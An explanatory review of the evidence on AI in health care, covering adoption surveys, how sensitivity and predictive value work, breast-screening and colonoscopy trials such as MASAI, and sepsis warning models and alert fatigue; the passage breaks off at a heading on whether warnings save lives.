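# Hopes and fears about artificial intelligence in health care: what the evidence supports

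## What does AI do in health care, and what would show that it helps?

Artificial intelligence (AI) in health care is software that learns patterns from large collections of scans, records or text and applies them to caring for patients or running hospitals. Computers have assisted doctors for decades, but older programs followed rules written by people ("if X, then Y") or used fairly simple statistical models. Most of the present interest comes from two later developments. Deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on large data sets, made software good at interpreting images. Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text, answer in ordinary language, so they can summarise, draft and converse on almost any medical subject.

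### The main kinds of system

The best-established AI tools in health care are image readers, which analyse a scan or photograph and mark what might be disease. Some, for example, screen photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. In October 2025, Angus, Khera and colleagues reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 1,200 AI tools as medical devices, most of them for imaging, and that about 90% of US health systems had adopted some imaging AI. Their report, *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, came from a summit convened by the medical journal JAMA.

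Risk predictors combine measurements from a patient's record, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, into a score for the chance of some event. They alert staff when the score passes a set level. Many hospitals use one for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Such alerts are a form of clinical decision support, software that gives a clinician advice or a warning about a particular patient.

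LLM advisers do a more open-ended version of the same job. A doctor types a question about a drug or a puzzling case and gets a written answer. OpenEvidence, a platform US doctors use this way, draws on the full text of JAMA and its sister journals, according to *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026).

The public mostly uses LLMs through chatbots, of which ChatGPT is the best known. Someone with a new rash can describe it to a chatbot and ask whether they need to see a doctor, and no health professional sees the exchange.

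AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, which the clinician then corrects and signs. Some also propose billing codes or possible diagnoses, so Angus and colleagues class them as "hybrid" tools, part office software and part clinical.

Billing and insurance tools have the least direct role in patient care. In the United States, an insurer often has to approve a treatment before it will pay, a step known as prior authorisation. Hospitals now use AI to write these requests, and insurers use AI to assess them. Such administrative software can still affect health. Angus and colleagues give the example of a program that schedules operating theatres. It could change how long patients wait for urgent surgery, but the hospital might never connect the change to the program because no rule requires anyone to evaluate it.

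### How many people use them

The most quoted figure for AI use among doctors is 81%. It comes from an American Medical Association (AMA) survey of 1,692 US physicians, which ran from 15 January to 2 February 2026, according to The ASCO Post's *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption*. The AMA presents the 81% as the share who use AI professionally. But Becker's Physician Leadership's *Physicians’ AI use doubles in 3 years* describes it as "awareness or use", and EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* gives 72% for physicians who reported at least one use. That share was 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The 72% is the safer figure, but even it may be too high, since participation was voluntary and doctors interested in AI were probably more likely to answer.

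These doctors use AI mostly for reading and writing. According to O'Reilly's account of the survey, 39% used it to summarise research and standards of care, 28% to document visits, charts or billing codes, and 17% to help with diagnosis. The company OpenEvidence estimates that 40% of US doctors use its own product every day, which is hard to reconcile with a survey in which only 39% used any AI tool to summarise research.

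The most reliable figures on hospitals' use of AI are also the oldest. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey answered by about half of the hospitals approached. In 2024, 71% of hospitals ran predictive AI within their electronic record system, up from 66% a year earlier. The most common use was forecasting the course of inpatients' illness. Use for billing grew fastest. Among hospitals with any predictive AI, the share using it to simplify billing rose from 36% to 61% in one year. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports from the same survey that 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI (the family that includes LLMs) in the record system, and another 24.7% planned to within a year. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption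 surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* describes a more recent but much smaller poll, in which a market-research firm asked executives at 120 health systems. It found that 75% of the systems had at least one AI application in 2026, compared with 59% in 2025.

AI scribes have spread unusually fast. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) examined the 2,784 US hospitals that use record software from Epic, the country's largest supplier, and classed 62.6% of them as adopters by June 2025. It used a broad definition of adoption, which included every hospital whose parent system had installed a scribe or was still installing one, even if no doctor at the hospital had switched it on yet.

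Surveys suggest that around a third of the public uses AI for health purposes. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults for the Pew Research Center in June 2026, and report in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that 34% had used a chatbot for at least one of eight health purposes. These included trying to work out the cause of symptoms (25%) and deciding whether to see a doctor (15%). The health-policy organisation KFF (2026) found that 29% used AI for health information at least once a month in May 2026, up from 17% in June 2024.

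### What people hope for and what they fear

Nearly everyone involved in health care has hopes for AI. Angus and colleagues describe considerable enthusiasm that it could ease long-standing problems of access, cost and quality through more accurate diagnosis, treatment that follows guidelines more closely, and faster or cheaper care. Physicians in the AMA survey expected the largest gains in diagnostic accuracy and efficiency, and 70% saw AI as a way to automate the chores that contribute to burnout. Hospital managers buy it to save labour and improve margins. Patients want speed and, often, a substitute for care they cannot get. In KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), about one in five of those who had asked a chatbot about health said that trouble affording or getting care was a major reason. The oldest hope is earlier detection of disease, which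 underlies both the image readers and the risk predictors.

Many of the same people voice the fears. Angus and colleagues cite evaluations in which consumer tools gave harmful advice or failed people in a mental health crisis. They list algorithmic bias and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it) among the worries that make health systems hesitate. They also find that for many tools nobody is clearly responsible for checking the effect on health. Loss of skill is the most widespread concern among doctors. In the AMA survey, 88% were at least mildly concerned about it, and the AMA adds that the worry was strongest among those with ten years or less in practice. The doctors also named patients' privacy as a top concern, and ranked clear rules on liability first among the regulatory steps that would earn their trust.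 KFF found that 44% of adults had little or no confidence that they could tell true from false in a chatbot's health information, and 26% of Pew's chatbot users were uncomfortable sharing personal health details with one. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72% of US adults think it is extremely or very important to be told when their doctor is using AI.

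These surveys measure what people believe about AI. About three quarters of the AMA's respondents think AI improves their ability to care for patients, and 95% of Pew's chatbot users find the information at least somewhat helpful, but people may also find a fluent wrong answer helpful. Judging whether the hopes are justified requires other evidence, most of which starts with a measure of accuracy.

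### What an accuracy figure means

Suppose 60 people in a group of 10,000 have a particular cancer. A test for it has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of people with the cancer, and a specificity of 98.5%, meaning it doesn't flag 98.5% of people without it. The test finds 48 of the 60 cancers and misses 12. It also wrongly flags 1.5% of the 9,940 people without cancer, which is about 149 people. Of the roughly 197 people flagged, 48 have cancer, so the test's positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition, is about 24%.

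Now give the identical test to 10,000 people of whom 600 have the cancer, perhaps patients whom doctors have already referred with symptoms.

| | 60 in 10,000 have the cancer | 600 in 10,000 have the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| With cancer, flagged | 48 | 480 |
| With cancer, missed | 12 | 120 |
| Without cancer, flagged | 149 | 141 |
| Without cancer, not flagged | 9,791 | 9,259 |
| Positive predictive value | 24% | 77% |

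Nothing about the test has changed. The false alarms barely move, because most people in either group are free of the disease, while the true findings rise tenfold. In general, if *p* is the proportion of people who have the condition,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

A developer who tests a model on a set of cases where disease is common can therefore report a higher predictive value than a screening clinic will get. The percentage of correct answers is an even worse guide. The test classifies 98.4% of people in the first group correctly, but a "test" that flagged nobody would score 99.4% while missing every case.

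Most AI models also produce a score, and someone has to choose how high it must be to trigger a flag. Lowering that threshold catches more sick people but also flags more healthy ones. Two hospitals using the same software with different thresholds can therefore differ in how many cases they miss and how many false alarms they raise.

### From a good score to a healthier patient

Evidence about medical AI comes at roughly four levels, and most of it sits at the lower two.

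A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with scoring rules. For LLMs, the cases are usually exam questions or vignettes, which are written descriptions of invented or disguised patients. Benchmarks are cheap and quick, and they allow a fair comparison between models, but whoever writes the cases has already done part of the doctor's work by picking out the facts that matter. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) summarises *The State of Clinical AI*, a January 2026 review by a network of Stanford and Harvard researchers. In one experiment the review covers, multiple-choice questions were altered so that the right answer became "none of the other answers". The medical content stayed the same, but accuracy fell sharply across leading models, in some cases by more than a third. Scores also dropped when models had to ask follow-up questions or work with incomplete information. The models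 in those studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better, but a high score on exam questions would still not show how a model handles a patient who forgets to mention chest pain. Handler also cites a review of more than 500 studies of medical AI. Nearly half of the studies relied on exam questions, and only 5% used data from real patients.

Testing a model on past patients is a step closer to practice. Researchers run it on old scans or records for which the diagnosis or outcome is already known, then calculate its sensitivity and specificity. A model that does well at the hospital that supplied its training data may do worse elsewhere, so the more convincing studies use external validation, which means testing on patients from other places or periods. Even then, a model can lose accuracy later through dataset shift, a change in patients, equipment or practice, which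 is one reason to monitor a tool after launch. A more basic limit is that old records cannot show what a clinician would have done with the model's output. Angus and colleagues define the intervention as the software, its screen design and the training of its users, and a retrospective study tests only the software.

Finding out what happens when people use an AI tool requires a prospective study, preferably a randomised trial, which assigns people, clinicians or clinics by chance to use it or not. Random assignment matters because hospitals that use AI differ from those that don't. Chang and colleagues found that 86% of hospitals belonging to a larger system used predictive AI in 2024, against 37% of independent ones. AI scribes were more common in hospitals with stronger finances, so if patients did better in the hospitals with AI, the money might be the cause.

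Many trials measure only how care is given, such as whether the doctor chose the recommended treatment or how long a note took to write. These process measures are useful and show effects quickly, and for some claims they are enough. If a company promises that its AI scribe will get doctors home earlier, a trial can test that by counting working hours, provided someone also checks the notes for dangerous mistakes. Testing a claim that patients will be healthier requires a trial that measures patient outcomes, such as death, hospital admission or recovery.

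Improving the process of care often fails to improve patients' outcomes because several steps must each succeed. Suppose a warning system flags 80 of every 100 patients who are about to deteriorate. If staff had already spotted half of those 80, the system identifies 40 they had missed. If staff act on half of these warnings, 20 patients get earlier treatment, and if that improves the outcome for one in five of them, 4 of the original 100 benefit. These numbers are invented, but the benefit typically shrinks in this way, and what remains has to be weighed against the harm and wasted time that false alarms cause. In cancer screening, a system that finds more tumours may be finding some that would never have made anyone ill.

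An effect that small takes a very large trial to detect. Such trials are slow, and measuring outcomes can cost more than building the tool. One study of whether a smartwatch could detect an irregular heartbeat enrolled more than 400,000 people and had no comparison group. Angus and colleagues conclude that few AI tools have gone through randomised trials and that running a conventional trial for every tool would be impractical. They favour faster designs, including trials that run inside the electronic record. Commercial incentives also discourage research on outcomes. The seller of a billing tool, for example, has good reason to show that it raises revenue but little reason to study how it affects patients.

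Trials of patient outcomes face a difficulty specific to AI, because they can take years and developers replace LLMs within months. The best evidence therefore usually concerns a model that is no longer on sale. It is often reasonable to expect a newer model with higher scores to be better for patients. But a trial also tests how busy people respond to the model's advice, and a software update has no predictable effect on their responses.

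## Does AI improve the reading of scans and screening tests?

AI has had its largest and most careful test in breast screening. European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), because a single reader misses too many cancers. Fewer than 1 in 100 women screened turn out to have cancer, so the work is repetitive, and radiologists are scarce. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could do part of this reading without increasing the number of missed cancers.

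### How MASAI worked

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four screening sites in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, a commercial program, Transpara version 1.7.0, first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist then read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*. The program also marked suspicious areas on the image.

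The figures below come from two reports on the trial. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) covers the screening itself, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) covers the two years afterwards.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
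|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI arm did 44% fewer readings than those in the control arm. The saving in hours may be smaller, because a radiologist may well spend longer on an image that the software has scored 10, but this is unlikely to offset such a large reduction. Radiologists in the AI arm also found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), or 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0. The number of false alarms barely changed. Subtracting the cancers from the recalls leaves 772 women in the AI arm and 765 in the control arm who had further tests and turned out not to have cancer.

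### Interval cancers and the "12% reduction"

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years if no further round is due. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. If better reading catches dangerous cancers sooner, fewer should appear between rounds. The interval cancer rate is also less misleading than the number of cancers found, which can rise because screening detects more harmless tumours. The trial's leader, Kristina Lång, told Live Science that the interval cancer rate is a very good stand-in for deaths from breast cancer.

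No reader could prevent all interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, because some tumours grow quickly after a truly clear mammogram. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the screening images of 46 women with interval cancers, taken with a three-dimensional form of mammography. They classed 41% as showing no sign of cancer even in hindsight. An AI model had marked the correct spot in 35%.

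MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, meant to show that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Researchers choose this design when the new method has some other advantage, in this case less work for radiologists, and the main worry is hidden harm. The margin in MASAI was 20%, so the trial had to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 1.2 times that of the control arm. At Swedish rates, a 20% rise would mean about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened.

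The interval cancer rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The upper end is just inside the non-inferiority margin. MASAI therefore showed that radiologists can do a little over half the readings without a large rise in missed cancers. It did not show that screening with AI is better, which a non-inferiority trial can do only if the whole interval is below 1.

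Women in the AI arm of the MASAI trial had 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 against 93, but a gap of 11 cases could easily be chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, from a European expert panel, correctly described the fall as nonsignificant. Gommers and colleagues themselves wrote that the study "was not powered to show superiority", as Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported. Much of the publicity overstated the result. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), citing The Lancet, reported that AI-supported mammography "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%. The manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical, put "12% reduction in interval cancer rate" in the headline of its *MASAI RCT* (2026). Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, wrote of "significant decreases", and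 Live Science called the trial the first proof that AI improves outcomes for patients with breast cancer.

If the true rates were exactly those observed, a trial would need roughly 570,000 women in each arm to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference. The evidence on the more aggressive subtypes, which featured in many headlines, is also uncertain. The AI arm had 43 interval cancers of these kinds and the control arm had 59, which is encouraging, but a gap at least that wide would occur about one time in nine even if AI had no effect.

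### Deaths, overdiagnosis and other programs

MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer, which would take many more years of follow-up. It also did not establish how much of the extra detection is overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have caused harm. A woman with such a cancer gets surgery or radiotherapy she does not need, and neither she nor her doctor can know this.

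Random assignment should have given both arms of the trial about the same number of women with cancer, but by the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI arm and 355 in the control arm. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI arm, and only 11 fewer were diagnosed afterwards. Chance may explain some of the difference of 65. The rest must be cancers that AI-supported reading caught early and that women in the control arm still have undetected, or cancers that would otherwise never have been found. Two years of follow-up is too short to tell how many are of each kind. Later screening rounds can help, because the control arm should gradually catch up if AI only led to earlier diagnoses.

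The evidence is mixed on whether the extra cancers were overdiagnosed. In situ cancers, abnormal cells that have not spread into the surrounding tissue and in some women never will, rose by 51% (68 with AI against 45 without), while invasive cancers rose by 24%. But about half of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade, the kind most likely to progress, and there was no increase in the lowest grade. The European panel argues that the extra cancers suggest real benefit because they were mostly small, invasive and free of spread to the lymph nodes. That is reasonable but not decisive, since an overdiagnosed invasive cancer would probably also be small and free of spread. A British study described in Allegretto's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* estimated that about 3.7% of the cancers found by ordinary screening are overdiagnosed. The rate could be higher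 among the extra cancers that AI finds.

Overdiagnosis would also inflate the sensitivity figure. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers, so finding harmless cancers raises it. If the AI arm had had the same 93 interval cancers as the control arm, its sensitivity would still have been 78%. About two thirds of the apparent improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest from having fewer interval cancers.

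MASAI's result may not apply to other software or other countries. The trial used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, and it did not record race or ethnicity. The workload saving also depends on having two radiologists read each mammogram. In the United States one radiologist usually does this, so a design that removes the second reader would not reduce the workload. Accuracy also varies between studies. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025, pooled results for AI working alone and found an average score of 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score in a new study could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96.

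Tests of Google's program in England show the problem of moving to a new setting. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a first test on 115,973 old mammograms, with 39 months of follow-up. The program flagged 54% of the cancers, compared with 44% for the first human reader, but it also raised slightly more false alarms. The program was then connected to 12 working sites, without affecting anyone's care. The incoming images differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the threshold for flagging a mammogram.

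Updating AI software can improve its detection of some cancers but not others. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a commercial mammography program on past patients. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings.

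A larger trial, EDITH, began in England in November 2026 and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). It will test whether the Swedish findings hold in a second health system.

### Finding polyps during colonoscopy

AI has been tested in more randomised trials for colonoscopy than for any other use in imaging. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer over many years. Doctors miss 20% to 26% of adenomas in routine practice, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*. Detection software analyses the video as the camera moves and draws a frame around anything that looks like a polyp.

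Most of these trials measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* combined 48 randomised trials with 38,986 patients. The three products with the best evidence raised the rate by 15%, 18% and 26%. A doctor who finds adenomas in 30 of every 100 patients would, with these increases, find them in about 35 to 38.

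Several recent trials found much less benefit from AI in colonoscopy. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, tested the software in Taiwan with doctors who already found many adenomas. A trial reported in the conference collection *Late‐breaking trials in IBD* also started from a high detection rate. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* studied ten examiners, each with more than ten years' experience. AGA's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* describes a trial in people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly raises the risk of bowel cancer.

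| Trial | People analysed | Adenoma found, with AI | Adenoma found, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | 1,356 | 58.5% | 53.3% |
| *Late‐breaking trials in IBD* | 1,373 | 54.7% | 53.9% |
| *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* | 914 | 34.5% | 32.9% |
| AGA (Lynch syndrome) | 733 | 34% | 31% |

All four differences favour AI, but none is statistically significant. The most likely explanation is that skilled and careful examiners miss less on their own, so the benefit of AI depends on the examiner.

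The kind of growth the software finds also matters. In the Taiwanese trial, the only significant gain was in the subgroup whose stool tests had shown traces of blood, and it came from tiny adenomas. Few of these would ever become dangerous, but finding them put patients on a schedule of more frequent colonoscopies. In the conference trial, doctors found advanced adenomas, the ones closest to cancer, in 5.5% of patients when using AI and 7.6% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The software helped them find sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are easy to overlook and can also lead to cancer. They found these in 9.0% of patients when using AI and 6.0% without it.

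None of these trials shows that AI prevents bowel cancer or saves lives. According to a commentary on the Taiwanese trial published by cancer.fr, nobody knows whether each additional percentage point of adenoma detection prevents a proportional number of cancers. A study of US-style record data, reported by HMP Global Learning Network, found fewer cancers between examinations for colonoscopies done in 2022–2025, when AI was coming into use, than for those done in 2015–2019. The difference may not be due to AI, because much else changed over those years and patients examined in 2025 have had little time to develop a cancer. The records also showed adenomas in only 1.8% and 3.6% of patients, a small fraction of the rates in the trials, so they were probably missing most adenomas.

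Colonoscopy's own effect on deaths from bowel cancer is uncertain. In a trial described by HMP Global Learning Network (2026), 0.41% of the screening group died of the disease over 13 years, against 0.47% of the group without screening, and the difference was not significant. Fewer people in the screening group did develop the disease. AI software that finds a few more small growths will have a smaller effect on deaths than colonoscopy itself, so researchers are measuring intermediate outcomes. University Hospital, Bordeaux's *Efficacy of CAD in Screening Colonoscopy* describes a trial of 592 people, begun in March 2026, that will count advanced adenomas after three years. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* reports that a large European trial is also under way, and that there is concern that trainees may come to depend on the software.

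### Trials that come closer to patients' health

A second Swedish breast-screening trial, ScreenTrustMRI, used AI to identify women who might need an MRI scan as well as a mammogram. MRI finds many cancers that mammograms miss, but it is too expensive, and there are too few trained staff, to offer it to everyone. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* explains that the researchers used a program to score mammograms that radiologists had judged clear, and invited women with scores in the top 6.9% to take part. They then decided at random which volunteers would have an MRI scan.

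*Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports the main results, published in The Lancet on 30 November 2026. Among 1,315 women followed for 27 months, 4.8 per 1,000 with MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 without it had an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 mm or a cancer that had reached the lymph nodes. If the arms were about equal in size, that is about 3 women with MRI and 17 without. This outcome matters more to patients than the number of cancers found, and the difference is large. But every woman in the trial had a high AI score, so the comparison tests the effect of MRI, not of AI. The high rate without MRI suggests that the program identifies women at real risk. Showing that it does so better than other methods would require a trial that compares them.

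Lin and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested whether AI alerts reduced deaths in a randomised trial of 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan. An AI model analysed electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and alerted doctors to patients at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, or about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the relative reduction ran from 1% to 30%, so the true benefit could be very small. High-risk patients received more intensive care when doctors got the alert, which may be why fewer died, but the researchers could not fully explain the effect. Few randomised trials have found that medical AI lowers deaths, and this one needs repeating in other hospitals.

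### Are radiologists becoming unnecessary?

Hospitals want more radiologists, ten years after the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training them because software would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. The New York Times article *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since Hinton's 2016 forecast. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. The Royal College of Radiologists, the British professional body, responded to the EDITH trial in November 2026 with *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, which warned that AI would not remove the immediate need for more radiologists to cut patients' delays.

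Hinton's prediction was more accurate about images than about jobs. Google's program found more cancers on old mammograms than the first human reader did. But reading screening mammograms is only one part of a radiologist's work, which also includes deciding which scan a patient needs, taking biopsies and discussing treatment with other doctors. MASAI cannot show whether software could read mammograms alone, because a radiologist read every one.

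## Can AI warn that a patient is about to get worse?

Patients who collapse in hospital have often had abnormal vital signs for about 24 hours beforehand, which staff sometimes overlook, according to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*. Edelson (2024) reports that up to 5% of inpatients deteriorate and links delays in stepping up their care to more deaths and longer stays. Hospitals had warning scores long before machine learning. England's standard score, NEWS2, uses vital signs but does not include age, frailty or blood tests, and it raises many false alarms. AI models can use much more of the patient's record, so the hope is that they will warn earlier and more accurately.

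Most of the evidence concerns sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Patients who get antibiotics and fluids early are more likely to survive, so a few hours' warning could matter a great deal.

### From past records to an alert

To build a model, developers label the records of past patients according to whether the event they want to predict, such as sepsis, occurred. A poor choice of event led one risk score to underrate Black patients' needs. A learning algorithm then finds which combinations of measurements tended to come before the event. Once installed in a hospital, the model calculates a new score for each patient at short intervals. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the largest US supplier of hospital record software, produces a score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes.

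The hospital sets a threshold, and a score above it triggers an alert on a nurse's or doctor's screen. The alert can help only after someone examines the patient, decides whether the alert is right, and orders tests or treatment.

To see what a lower threshold costs, suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis. With invented but realistic numbers, three thresholds might give these results:

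| Score that triggers an alert | Sepsis patients flagged | Other patients flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| 40 | 35 | 150 | 19% |
| 20 | 45 | 400 | 10% |

Lowering the threshold from 60 to 40 finds 15 more cases and adds 120 false alarms, or 8 for each extra case. Lowering it again to 20 finds another 10 cases, with 25 false alarms for each. The ratio rises because sepsis patients with low scores look much like patients without sepsis.

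### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested the model on 38,455 past hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model flagged 6,971 stays, and 843 of these involved sepsis. It therefore caught 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity), and 12% of its flags were correct (its positive predictive value). Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find each true case, even if each patient set off only one alert.

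Doctors had already recognised many of those 843 cases. Only 183 of these patients had not received antibiotics promptly, so the model flagged 38 patients for each one whose treatment it might have sped up.

Researchers often sum up such a model by its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The Michigan researchers found an AUC of 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies and found 0.65, and it put the range Epic had reported at 0.76 to 0.83. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic disputed the Michigan findings. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate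 than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which are a poor guide to when the illness began.

The model's inputs also included antibiotic orders, which was a flaw because a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. The order raises the score, and if the patient turns out to have sepsis, the prediction counts as correct even though it came too late to be useful. A developer testing such a model on old records can easily miss the problem, because the score does rise before the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. Researchers can detect it only by checking whether the score rose before the doctor acted.

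### Why accuracy changes from one hospital to the next

Epic released a redesigned version in 2022 that hospitals can retune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, all of which had retuned it. The new version was better than the old one in all four systems, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 on the same patients. It kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. Among the cases it caught, the typical lead over the clinician was between 1.4 and 7.1 hours.

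To compare the sites fairly, Wong and colleagues worked out what threshold each would need to catch 60% of cases.

| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
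| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed far more than 40% of its cases, so Wong and colleagues advise each hospital to test the model on its own patients first.

Part of the variation comes from differences between the hospitals' patients, a problem known as dataset shift. Michigan and Oregon supplied data from large referral hospitals, whose patients have more complicated illnesses. More than half of their sepsis cases began after the patient had left the emergency department, compared with 29% at Emory. Sepsis is harder to detect in someone already very ill for another reason, because abnormal readings could have several causes.

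Version 2's performance also depends on how quickly a hospital runs blood counts, which varies, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour of a visit without one. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the definition of sepsis before the model had a usable score, and the study excluded them. Including them, the model would have caught about 42% of Michigan's cases instead of 60%.

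A model can also lose accuracy while it stays in the same hospital. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes how the Covid-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients and disrupted a sepsis model. If a new virus fills the wards with feverish, breathless people, those signs no longer indicate the same risk of sepsis as they did in the earlier patients the model learned from.

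Moving a model to another country can combine these problems. In *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock*, Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues (2022) tried to bring a score developed on American data to a Dutch intensive care unit, but had difficulties with the type of patient, the measurements available and the definition of septic shock.

### Alert fatigue

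Even with the better model, staff would have to handle or silence between 21 and 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that develops within 12 hours, as the bottom row of the table shows. When nearly every alarm is false, people start to ignore them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Users of most warning systems respond to only 6% to 45% of alerts, according to researchers quoted in Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*.

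Because of alert fatigue, a more sensitive setting can help fewer patients. In the invented example above, a threshold of 40 flags 35 of the 50 sepsis patients. If staff act on 80% of alerts, 28 of those patients get attention. A threshold of 20 flags 45 patients, but if the extra false alarms cut the response rate to 50%, only 22 or 23 get attention.

Hospitals can suppress repeat alerts for the same patient. Wong and colleagues simulated silencing alerts for eight hours after each one. This greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of those left were still false. A nurse can filter out some of these with a quick bedside check, though this takes the nurse's time.

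Clinicians were unusually attentive to alerts from the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis model developed by researchers at Johns Hopkins University. They evaluated almost 90% of the alerts, more than half of them within an hour.

### Do the warnings save lives?

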